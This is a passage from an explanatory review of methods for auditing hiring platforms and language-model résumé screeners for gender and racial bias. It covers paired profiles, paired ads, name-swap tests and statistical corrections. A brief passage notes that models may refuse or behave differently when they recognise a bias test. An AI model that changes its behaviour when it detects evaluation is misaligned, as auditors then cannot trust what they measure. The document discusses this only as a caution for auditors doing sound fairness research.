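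These gaps are small partly because both members of a pair had the same occupation and were looking for another job in it. The audit could therefore detect steering within accounting or sales, but not from one to the other. It would understate the bias of a board that showed more secretarial jobs to women with no specific job in mind.

### How the first lists show that gender is an input

The researchers recorded the Round 0 lists before using the profiles to click on or apply to any jobs, and before recruiters had time to react. The boards' software could therefore use only the contents of the profiles, which were identical apart from the name and gender. A systematic difference in the recommended jobs means that the software used one or both of these. Zhang and Kuhn think it used the gender field, since every profile has one and China doesn't explicitly prohibit matching algorithms from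 using it.

A difference between the two profiles' lists would not be enough to show gender bias. Job boards often spread popular vacancies across job seekers so that employers don't get swamped, so recommending a job to one profile may make it less likely to appear for the other. Processing the two profiles a moment apart can also make the lists differ. But neither process would consistently show the ads that mention appearance to the woman. In Round 0, the ads that only women saw contained 0.55 standard deviations more stereotypically female content than the ads that only men saw. That difference is about 17 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

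The evidence from Round 0 is weaker for the other characteristics. The ads that only men saw requested 0.17 years more experience, which was clearly significant. They were also more likely to come from large firms, but that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference in pay was 2,389 yuan with a standard error of 2,502, so the first lists alone don't establish a pay gap. It became significant only with the much larger sample from all rounds. By then recruiters had seen the profiles, so their reactions could have caused some of the gap.

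A board can produce these results without an explicit rule about women. Its software may have learned from earlier applications that women more often apply for jobs with regular hours, and then used a new profile's gender to predict what its owner wants. Zhang and Kuhn observe that such guesses help women who want typical hours and duties find them quickly, but make the search harder for women who want something else. They suggest that boards ask job seekers about their preferences instead.

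The later rounds show how account histories add noise. The share of ads in the top ten that only one member of a pair saw rose from 9.7 percent in Round 0 to 17.6 percent at the end. Part of this rise could also occur between two identical male applicants. If a recruiter happens to notice one of them, the board recommends similar jobs, he applies for them, and his list becomes less like the other's. Zhang and Kuhn had no control pairs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 17.6 percent is related to gender.

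The gap in stereotypically female content is more informative because it has a direction. It grew from just over 0.04 to over 0.10 standard deviations in the top ten, while the gaps in pay, education, experience, firm size and male content showed no significant trend. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often had larger gaps in female content afterwards, which suggests that recruiters' reactions added to the difference. This evidence is weaker than that from Round 0 because the researchers assigned gender but did not control how many views a pair received.

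### Pairing similar jobs instead of similar people

Outsiders who can't create convincing profiles can still buy job ads and see who receives them. But if an ad for engineers reaches mostly men, the platform can answer that most of the qualified people in the audience were men. Three years before their work on inferred race, Imana and colleagues tried to rule out this answer by running two ads at once for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces.

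One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. About 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas is presumably qualified to deliver groceries, so a platform that targeted ads only by qualifications should show both to audiences with about the same share of women. Another pair advertised for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and a third for sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer.

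The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad, but LinkedIn reported only their county, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, taking only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half. A view from a county in the first half therefore came from a man. For some audiences, they swapped the halves. If the apparent gender gap existed only because people in one half of the counties liked Instacart better, it would reverse after the swap.

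The researchers ran the two ads in each pair at the same time, so both faced the same users and competing advertisers. They ran pairs for different occupations one after another so that the pairs wouldn't bid against each other. They generally used a new audience for each repetition, because the platform might otherwise use data on who responded to the first ad when delivering the next.

To compare the two ads, they used a standard test for a difference between proportions:

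*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are women's shares of each ad's views, *s* is their share of the two ads' combined views, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of views. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. If women accounted for 45 percent of one ad's views and 40 percent of the other's, with 1,000 views each, *z* would be 2.3. With 340 views each, it would be only 1.3.

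On Facebook, the audience for the Domino's ad had a significantly larger share of men than the audience for the Instacart ad, in line with the companies' workforces. On LinkedIn, the difference was not significant. Across the whole study, Imana and colleagues found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications couldn't justify, and no such skew on LinkedIn. The LinkedIn result doesn't exclude a small effect, because every ad had at least 340 views, and with 340 the test would miss most differences of less than about seven percentage points.

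Zhang and Kuhn object that auditors who buy ads have little control over the qualifications of the people who see them. They note that the method treats a platform as fair if women make up the same share of viewers for jewellery sales ads as for car sales ads, because both jobs require sales skills. The objection has some force for that pair. Customers may reasonably expect a car salesperson to know about engines, and if a larger share of the men than of the women in the audience do, a difference in delivery could reflect a real qualification. The objection is much weaker for the driver ads, because the design only requires that anyone qualified for one job is also qualified for the other, not that the men and women in the audience are equally qualified.

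A more serious weakness is that the test can detect only a difference between two ads. If women made up half of the qualified people online but a platform showed both driving jobs to an audience that was 80 percent male, the two audiences would match and the audit would find nothing. A difference can also have a cause that the platform might consider innocent. For example, more women may click on Instacart ads because more of them already use the service. Imana and colleagues still count the resulting difference as discriminatory delivery, since liking a brand is not a qualification.

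Paired job ads capture the effects of past behaviour, which new profiles lack. The people who see the ads have years of real clicks, purchases and contacts, so an audit can detect a platform that uses this history to sort its members by gender. Auditors need no false accounts and no more cooperation from the platform than any advertiser gets. Each campaign in the study had a budget of $50 and linked to a real vacancy.

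### Ad prices as a cause

An ad can reach fewer women even if the platform doesn't rate them as less qualified and nobody wants to exclude them. Zhang and Kuhn cite a field experiment by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019), who bought job ads on Facebook and found that women were less likely than men to see them. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to ad prices. Retailers pay more to reach women, so an algorithm designed to get the most out of each advertiser's budget shows the retail ads to women and the job ads to men.

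Suppose a view by a man costs one cent and a view by a woman costs two. An employer with $50 who spends half on each gets 2,500 views by men and 1,250 by women, so women make up a third of the audience. An algorithm set to maximise total views would reach an even smaller share of women, because it would keep buying views by men until it ran out of men who were cheaper to reach.

Under this explanation, a single job ad could reach mostly men entirely because shoe advertisements raise the price of showing ads to women. Paired ads largely rule this out because both employers face the same prices at the same time. For the same reason, paired ads can't measure how many women miss both jobs because of the price. Zhang and Kuhn argue that this problem doesn't arise on job boards, where job ads don't compete with consumer advertising.

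Women who never learn of the vacancy are just as badly off when the gap has a commercial cause, but the remedy is different. If the gap came from the auction, removing gender from the relevance model would not reduce it. The platform would have to change how it spends employers' budgets, for example by buying views from men and women in fixed proportions, which would use gender explicitly.

### LinkedIn users who changed their gender

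In late 2025, LinkedIn users ran their own version of the test on their posts. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* says that many women reported wider reach after hiding their gender or presenting themselves as men. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) collected some of the results. Lucy Ferguson changed her first name to a man's for 24 hours and reported that views of her content rose by 818 percent compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported that her reach rose by 220 percent. A reporter for the news agency AFP also saw a jump from one week to the next, according to Dawn's *Women change pronouns, don fake moustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight*.

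Cass Cooper, a Black writer, lost much of her reach when she posted as a white man and even more when she posted as a Black man, according to Business Report (2025). Sifted reports that some men who changed their profile gender to female lost engagement, while others noticed little change.

LinkedIn denied that gender was responsible. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, as saying that the algorithms don't use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. She added that LinkedIn had tested a number of the users' posts and found that gender and pronouns didn't influence their distribution. She also argued that comparing someone's posts side by side doesn't establish bias, and that more content now competes for attention.

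Her denial concerns the direct effect. As Hinchliffe points out, LinkedIn does use position, industry, network and activity, and men may have an advantage in all of these. The tests examined posts in the feed, so they provide no direct evidence about how LinkedIn ranks candidates for recruiters.

Jain is right that the comparisons prove little. The women compared different weeks, and usually different posts, without an unchanged account for comparison. A post's reach depends on its subject, the time of day and who comments early. The user whose post started the trend had also reworded her posts. Announcing the experiment could also attract readers, since it quickly became a popular topic on the site.

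Someone frustrated by a bad week is more likely to try the switch, and an ordinary week will then look like a success. If her posts usually reach 1,000 people but reached only 300 that week, a return to normal is a rise of 233 percent, slightly more than Taylor's. People with dramatic results are also more likely to publish them.

Changing a profile's name or photo to a man's may change how readers respond, and the software may then promote whatever gets a response. Social Media Today notes that some users avoided this by changing only the gender setting in their personal information. Even then, their reach might have risen simply because they edited their profiles.

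Users could run a much better test with their real accounts. Each would keep the same name and photo, set the gender field to male in five randomly chosen weeks out of ten and to female in the other five, and post on the same days about similar subjects. There are 252 ways to choose the five weeks, so if the setting had no effect, the chance that posts would reach more people in every male week than in any female week is 1 in 252. A second group would change an irrelevant setting on the same schedule to show whether an edit alone increases reach. Participants would have to sign up before the first switch and report all results, including those that show no effect.

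## Swapping names and group labels in résumés ranked by language models

Some hiring products now use language models to read and rank applications. An auditor who can query the same model can run a paired-profile test without using the live platform, by submitting a résumé, changing the name, and submitting it again. The auditor does not need to get fake accounts past spam detection or worry that a recruiter will react to one copy before the other.

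### How a language model produces a ranking

The simplest method is to score applicants separately. The model reads one résumé and the job ad and returns a score, and ordinary software then sorts the applicants by score. Many applicants will get the same score, so the ranking needs another way to break ties.

In a head-to-head comparison, the model reads two résumés and picks one, and software turns the wins and losses into a ranking. A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs, so a product would normally compare only some of them. The model can also read the whole list at once and return it in ranked order. This takes a single query, but the original order of the résumés can affect the result.

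Similarity search works differently. An embedding model, a language model that turns text into a long list of numbers instead of writing an answer, converts the job ad and each résumé into vectors *a* and *b*. Software then ranks the résumés by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Texts with similar content tend to point in similar directions and get a similarity close to 1.

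All four methods are easy to test in bulk. One audit described below collected over two million choices from 29 models, a volume no job board would allow from invented accounts.

The disadvantage is that the auditor tests the model, not the product. A platform adds its own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and may combine the model's score with clicks and predicted replies. It can also replace the model at any time. A gap found offline may therefore disappear in the product, and the product may have faults that no offline test would reveal. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, reports one such fault in the recruitment platform Talenteria. The group told the platform to reject anyone scoring below 6 out of 10. Two identical candidates who scored 2.83 went into the reject folder, but others with the same score did not.

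### Identical pairs: fourteen models and one changed name

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early and widely cited audit, used similarity search to test whether embedding models treated résumés differently by race and gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the models in that audit favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons, and that Black men fared worst. The 85 percent figure measures how often white-associated names were favoured, not how many places a Black applicant would lose.

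Later audits mostly suggest the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied the design of the large field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. The researchers wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real ads for entry-level jobs in the US, making 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men with women.

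The table shows six of the 14 models. A positive gap means that the model approved more white or male candidates.

| Model and release date | Approved, race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
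| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white or male candidates. Nine of the other 13 significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

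How much a gap matters depends on the share of candidates the model approves. GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 92 percent of white-named and 90 percent of Black-named candidates, an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku approved roughly 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023. The comparison among later models is much better supported. The prompt gave each ad's employer, job title, location and date but no duties or requirements, so the models had little basis for judging fit. The models also answered only yes or no, which doesn't rank the approved candidates, and a recruiter with 300 approvals would need a ranking.

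### Varied pairs: what a group label is worth in experience

Auditors can test whether a name or group label changes a résumé's ranking by comparing two résumés that are otherwise identical. To compare that change with the effect of a better qualification, they have to vary the qualifications too.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, varied group labels in résumés for 177 US occupations. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with different education, experience, grades and skills. They made eight versions of each candidate's résumé, covering all combinations of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not, and stated these attributes in a block near the top. They then drew 400 random pairs from the resulting 800 résumés, always pairing two different candidates. Each model received the job requirements and both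 résumés in random order and picked one résumé, making 70,800 choices across all occupations.

A regression then separates the influence of each difference between the two candidates:

log(odds of picking A over B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B), over all attributes

In the 20 models that had received training to follow instructions, a year of education had a weight of 0.122 and a year of work experience 0.522. Dividing a group's weight by either number expresses it in time:

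| | Weight | In months of education | In months of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.119 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Black instead of white | +0.079 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Disabled instead of not disabled | −0.066 | −6.5 | −1.5 |

Wang, Shen and Thaler measure the effects in years of education, and report that being a woman helps a candidate about as much as an extra year of schooling. The same effect equals less than three months of work experience, because the models gave a year of work over four times the weight of a year of schooling. An auditor should report the effect in terms of both education and experience.

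Between equally qualified candidates, a weight of 0.119 means the model picks the woman about 53 percent of the time. If the man has one more year of experience, her chance falls to 40 percent. Group membership therefore matters mainly when candidates are similarly qualified. The comparison assumes that every year of experience counts the same, although a second year probably matters more than a twelfth.

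The disability penalty was larger for candidates with no work history (a weight of −0.121) than for those with experience (−0.072). This pattern resembles statistical discrimination.

The title's claim about alignment, the training that adapts a model to human instructions and preferences, needs context because alignment made the models' choices depend far more on everything in the résumé. The study compared ten aligned models with versions that had not had this training. Alignment raised the weight for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent, and increased the disability penalty by 152 percent. It also raised the weights of all the qualifications by 235 to 352 percent, because the versions without it chose almost at random. Relative to qualifications, the changes are much smaller. By the paper's coefficients, the advantage for women rose from the equivalent of 1.2 years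 of education to 1.3, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.

### Differences that averages hide

A model can show no average gap between groups and still decide differently on the two candidates in a pair. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b approved only the white-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But these pairs made up 12 percent of the total, and because the model approved only about 13 percent of candidates, it rejected the otherwise identical Black-named candidate in more than two in five of the pairs where it approved the white-named one.

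It isn't clear how many of these reversals are due to race. Swapping one white name for another, or sending the same résumé twice, might produce almost as many, and the study tested neither.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied products in which one model summarises a résumé and a recruiter or another model reads the summary. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, and each résumé appeared under names from eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of a summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant fitted the job. The summaries almost never contained the applicant's name, so any effect of the name on the reader had to come through the wording.

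The factual sentences barely changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed. For one chief executive applicant, Llama used the phrase "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that rates how much initiative a text attributes to someone scored the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90, although a human reader might hardly notice the difference.

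Two models then acted as judges and rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of name pairs in which one version reaches the pass mark and the other doesn't. If *k* of the eight versions pass, it is *k*(8 − *k*)/28, so an applicant who passes under six names and fails under two has a flip rate of 43 percent. With a pass mark of 6 and summaries written by Gemma, the averages were:

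| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the original résumés. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group averages no longer differed significantly, but individual results were less stable. An audit that compared only group averages would have found an improvement and missed the loss of stability.

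Nghiem and colleagues also ran every summary twice under the same name. Where changing the name caused an unusually large difference in the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name usually did too. The overlap was 72 to 88 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent if the two were unrelated. Most of the instability therefore seems to affect applicants whose results vary even when the name stays the same. This is unfair to them, but it is weak evidence of discrimination against a group. Platforms could also check for this instability easily, without data on race or gender, by running each résumé twice and sending the unstable cases to a person.

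### Small changes in score, larger changes in rank

In August 2026, a team mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup published *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated audit for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to manage applications. The team had a language model write résumés for 100 neutral candidates for each of five jobs, including some unsuited candidates, and then rewrite each résumé in nine ways that each signalled a different identity. An embedding model ranked the résumés by similarity to the job description.

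The average score changed by between 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the team's limit of 0.02, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100. Scores in a ranking often lie close together. If 100 candidates were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, a drop of 0.02 would pass the team's test but move a candidate down ten places.

The share of candidates who cross the boundary of the top ten also depends on the denominator. The pipeline divides by all 500 candidates, most of whom were never near the boundary. By that measure, at most 3.2 percent crossed in either direction, which is within its 5 percent limit. Of the 50 people in the five top tens, four to eight (8 to 16 percent) lost their place, depending on the variant.

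These movements are hard to interpret as bias because each variant changed several attributes at once. The first turned a young man who lived nearby and spoke only French into an older woman who lived further away and also spoke English. A model also rewrote each résumé, so some of the movement may come from wording. Ranking a second neutral rewrite of each résumé would have shown how much.

The more serious problem is that the pipeline ranked each résumé only against others of the same variant. If the ranker took 0.01 off every older woman's score, all 100 older women would keep their ranks, and the checks on rank, shortlisting and impact ratio would show no difference. Only the check on scores could detect the penalty, and a change that small would not fail it. A better test would be to insert one altered résumé at a time into the neutral list and record how far it moves.

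Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration and say that the audit needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

### Order, ties and the wording of the prompt

Head-to-head tests have an obvious weakness. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks whichever résumé comes first 60 percent of the time. If the auditor always puts the man first, men win 60 percent of the comparisons and women 40 percent, and the audit reports a 20-point preference for men that doesn't exist. In general:

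false gap = (2*f* − 1) × (2*m* − 1)

Here *f* is how often the model picks the first résumé and *m* is how often the man comes first. Ordering each pair by coin toss brings *m* close to one half, but if the man still comes first in 55 percent of pairs, the false gap is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points, about the size of the racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo. Running every pair in both orders makes *m* exactly one half.

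Putting each gender first equally often removes the false gender gap caused by résumé order. But the audit still loses information if a model nearly always picks the first résumé, because gender can then affect the choice in only a few comparisons.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) audited nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, using résumés written for professional jobs in Sydney. It varied only a passage about community activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the prompt required a choice between near-identical résumés, the models overwhelmingly picked the first. In these comparisons, they selected minority résumés only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. When the prompt allowed a tie, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. When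 the models scored résumés separately, the difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. That seems right if the figure is meant to show how strongly the models distinguished between the groups, but perhaps not if it is meant to show what would happen to applicants. The study's main comparison ran each pair in both orders, so position couldn't have favoured one group, and the text of the passages probably mattered as well. If a product forces the model to choose, even a trivial preference would produce a lopsided result. The auditor should therefore allow ties only if the product does, and should also report the separate scores.

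By contrast, Wang, Shen and Thaler found no significant effect of order across their 20 aligned models. Their résumés differed in real qualifications, which gave the models another basis for choosing. Some models may also have favoured the first résumé and others the second, which could have cancelled out in the combined result.

Another way to handle ties is to score résumés first and rank them afterwards. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to score male, female and neutral versions of 300 real résumés. Tied versions shared the average of their ranks, so if the female version scored 8 and the other two scored 7, the female version ranked first and the others both ranked 2.5. Seven of the ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries. The researchers preferred scores partly because models often refuse questions that make them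 choose between groups, and a model that refuses every question would appear unbiased.

Refusals are one sign that a model may respond to the test itself. During the ManpowerGroup team's work, the models that wrote the résumés sometimes responded with requests to confirm that the task was for a legitimate bias audit. A ranker might also behave differently when given two copies of one résumé that differ only in the words "Black" and "white". Showing one résumé per query and varying the pairs both help, but neither is a complete safeguard, since the names that Gao and colleagues used come from famous published experiments that may have been in the models' training data.

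The wording of the job ad can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open-weight models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Ads with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and ads with words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. The job titles changed along with the wording, so vocabulary alone may not explain the gender result. In the race test, the titles stayed the same, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates considerably. An audit that uses only one style of ad could miss either effect.

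Including a résumé with no name can reveal effects that a comparison of only men with women would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that one model rated a poorly qualified candidate lower when the résumé had either a man's or a woman's name, while another rated a well-qualified candidate higher in both cases.

### When the same CV gets different scores

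Privacy International's trial of Talenteria and Manatal in early 2026 shows how much scores can vary even when the listing and candidate stay the same. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then had ten copies of the same candidate apply, one to each listing.

On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving eight of the ten copies a match of 28 percent. But identical copies of a CV written by ChatGPT received matches of 55 and 78 percent. In sixteen video interviews with scripted answers, the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

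Talenteria (2026) replied that AI-based evaluation "may involve some variability" and that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It told Privacy International that it had since moved to a newer model. Manatal didn't respond. The tests used free trials.

An auditor who had submitted one man's résumé and one woman's to Talenteria could have found a gap of 1.7 points from noise alone. If the ten scores follow a bell curve, their range of 1.73 implies a standard deviation of about 0.56 for a single score and about 0.8 for the difference between two. By this rough estimate, an auditor would need about 120 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 0.2 points. The pairs should cover many résumés and ads, with a few exact repeats to measure the noise.

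Researchers often set a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time. This removes most of the deliberate randomness, but Nghiem and colleagues note that modern systems still aren't strictly deterministic. A zero temperature also hides variation that applicants would face if the product uses a higher setting.

A model's results can also vary under the same prompt. GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of candidates in Gao and colleagues' race test but 45 percent in their gender test, with the same ads and instructions. They don't explain the difference, which is many times larger than any race or gender gap they measured.

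### Why the findings conflict

| Audit | Task | Signal | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Similarity search | Names | Against Black men especially |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no, one résumé at a time | Names | For white and male names in one 2023 model; later for Black and female names, or no gap |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | Choice between two different candidates | Stated labels | For women and Black candidates; against disabled candidates |
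| Chen and Xiao | Separate scores | Activities and interests | Almost none |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Recommendation from 1 to 10 | Stated labels | Depends on the job ad |

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. Using the same résumés and prompt throughout, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo differed from all the later models they tested. But age can't explain all of it, because researchers have also disagreed about GPT-3.5. *JobFair* describes five earlier studies of that model, with conflicting results. For example, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) found that it favoured male and white names, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found bias against men and Black candidates, and Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable bias. These studies used different résumés, names and tasks.

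Gao and colleagues suggest that models first learned a preference for white names from ordinary text and that alignment later reversed it. The comparison by Wang, Shen and Thaler only partly supports this. Alignment did increase the weight given to being Black or a woman, but the unaligned versions already leaned slightly the same way. That comparison used stated labels, however, and a distinctive name may convey more than race. GPT-3.5-turbo was also already aligned, so any reversal would have to come from a change in alignment training.

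The type of model probably also matters. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models compare texts rather than follow an instruction to judge a candidate, so training in fair treatment is less likely to influence them. A platform that uses similarity search to retrieve candidates and an aligned model to reorder them could have opposite biases at the two stages.

Some conflicts between studies may also come from averaging over groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that in the 2025 version of the audit by An, Huang and colleagues, which used over 360,000 résumés, leading models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. A test that reported results only by race could find almost no difference in such data. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for combined effects of this kind and found none that were significant. Running the same models on one set of résumés, once with names and once with labels,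 would show whether the choice between names and labels accounts for the difference.

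## Whether identical profiles give a misleading estimate

Making two profiles identical removes every difference an employer can see, but the employer may still guess at what a résumé leaves out, such as reliability. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that these guesses can make a paired test show discrimination where none exists or hide discrimination that does. This can happen even if employers think the two groups are equally good on average, as long as they believe one group varies more.

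### How a difference in spread becomes a gap

Suppose employers call an applicant when visible quality plus unseen quality exceeds 1. Unseen quality follows a bell curve and averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Each employer guesses an applicant's unseen quality, and the guesses vary as widely as unseen quality does in that applicant's group. In the last column, employers also subtract a penalty of 0.5 from everyone in group B.

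| Visible quality | Group A called | Group B called | Group B called, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 63% |

An applicant with a weak résumé gets a call only if the employer guesses that their unseen qualifications are unusually good. An applicant with a strong résumé gets one unless the employer guesses that they are unusually bad. Both kinds of guess are more common for group B, because its unseen qualifications vary more. A researcher who sent only weak résumés would therefore report a 9-point bias against group A, and one who sent only strong résumés would report a 9-point bias against group B, even though employers held both groups to the same standard.

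The last column shows the opposite mistake. Employers mark down everyone in group B, but a test with weak résumés finds identical call rates.

In this model, if there is no penalty and employers call fewer than half of the applicants, the group with the wider spread has the advantage. Most résumé experiments have call rates well below half, so the direction of the error depends mainly on which group employers think varies more, which is hard to know. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) notes that early theorists thought a wider spread for Black workers plausible, but that Neumark's own earlier research found no evidence that employers had better information about white workers.

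In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) applied the objection to audits in which trained Black and white testers applied for jobs in person. Only the white tester got the job in 46 of 241 audits in Washington, and only the Black tester in 14. The figures were 19 and 9 out of 197 in Chicago, and 7 and 12 out of 145 in Denver. Heckman stressed that employers treated both testers alike in most audits, and wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in the data.

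That reading seems too relaxed. In over four fifths of the audits with equal treatment, neither tester got the job, and Gao and colleagues note of their own test that only pairs with different decisions provide information about the gap. If the audits were independent, a split of 46 to 14 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But Heckman worried less about chance than about how much employers thought each group varied. If they believed that white applicants varied more, the same split could arise even if they had no lower opinion of Black applicants and set no higher bar for them.

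Using paper applications instead of testers solves some other problems. Testers in the Washington and Chicago audits were told during training about pervasive discrimination, which could have affected how they behaved in interviews. Paper applications remove that risk, but employers can still make guesses about the applicant.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark showed that a researcher can estimate the spreads by varying the quality of the profiles. The model behind the table is:

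call rate = Φ[(visible quality − penalty − bar) ÷ spread]

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so a researcher can convert each call rate back into the number in square brackets. For group A, rates of 16 and 84 percent become −1 and +1. For group B with the penalty, 16 and 63 percent become −1 and about +0.33. The same two points of visible quality raised group A's number by 2 but group B's by only 1.33, so group B's spread must be 1.5 times as wide. Multiplying group B's numbers by 1.5 gives −1.5 and +0.5. Both are below group A's numbers by half a point, which is the penalty.

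With real data, a regression called a heteroskedastic probit does this for many résumé characteristics at once. It depends on three assumptions:

- Employers call applicants whose expected quality passes a threshold.
- Unseen quality follows a bell curve.
- Each characteristic adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If employers give a Black applicant less credit than a white one for the same honours degree, better qualifications will raise Black applicants' callback rate by less, and this discrimination will be wrongly counted as a wider spread. Neumark proposes a partial check. If only the spreads differ, the effects of a degree, an award and a year's experience should all be weaker for one group by the same factor. In simulations of one case where the assumption was false, the size of the estimate was wrong, but its sign was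 always correct.

The method needs résumés of varying quality, which few experiments have. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of Boston and Chicago employers had them. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. Those four rates alone would imply that the spread for Black applicants was more than three times as wide as for white applicants, but such a comparison is very noisy. Neumark used all the résumé characteristics and estimated that ratio at 1.15 to 1.37, depending on the specification.

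The correction raised the estimated racial gap from about 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9. Neumark concludes that the original study understated discrimination. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem from the larger estimate, because the correction also increased the margin of error about sixfold and none of the ratios differed significantly from 1.

### What happened in other experiments

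In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten experiments with suitable data. The table shows seven of the 13 labour-market estimates, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets. A negative gap means fewer calls for the minority group, or for Malays in the Malaysian study, where they are the majority. The ratio is that group's spread divided by the comparison group's.

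| Country and group | Original gap | Corrected gap | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Turkish names | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Sweden, Middle Eastern names | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 (1.0) | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Malaysia, Malay applicants | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Canada, Chinese applicants | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
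| Canada, Pakistani applicants | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| US, Black names | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

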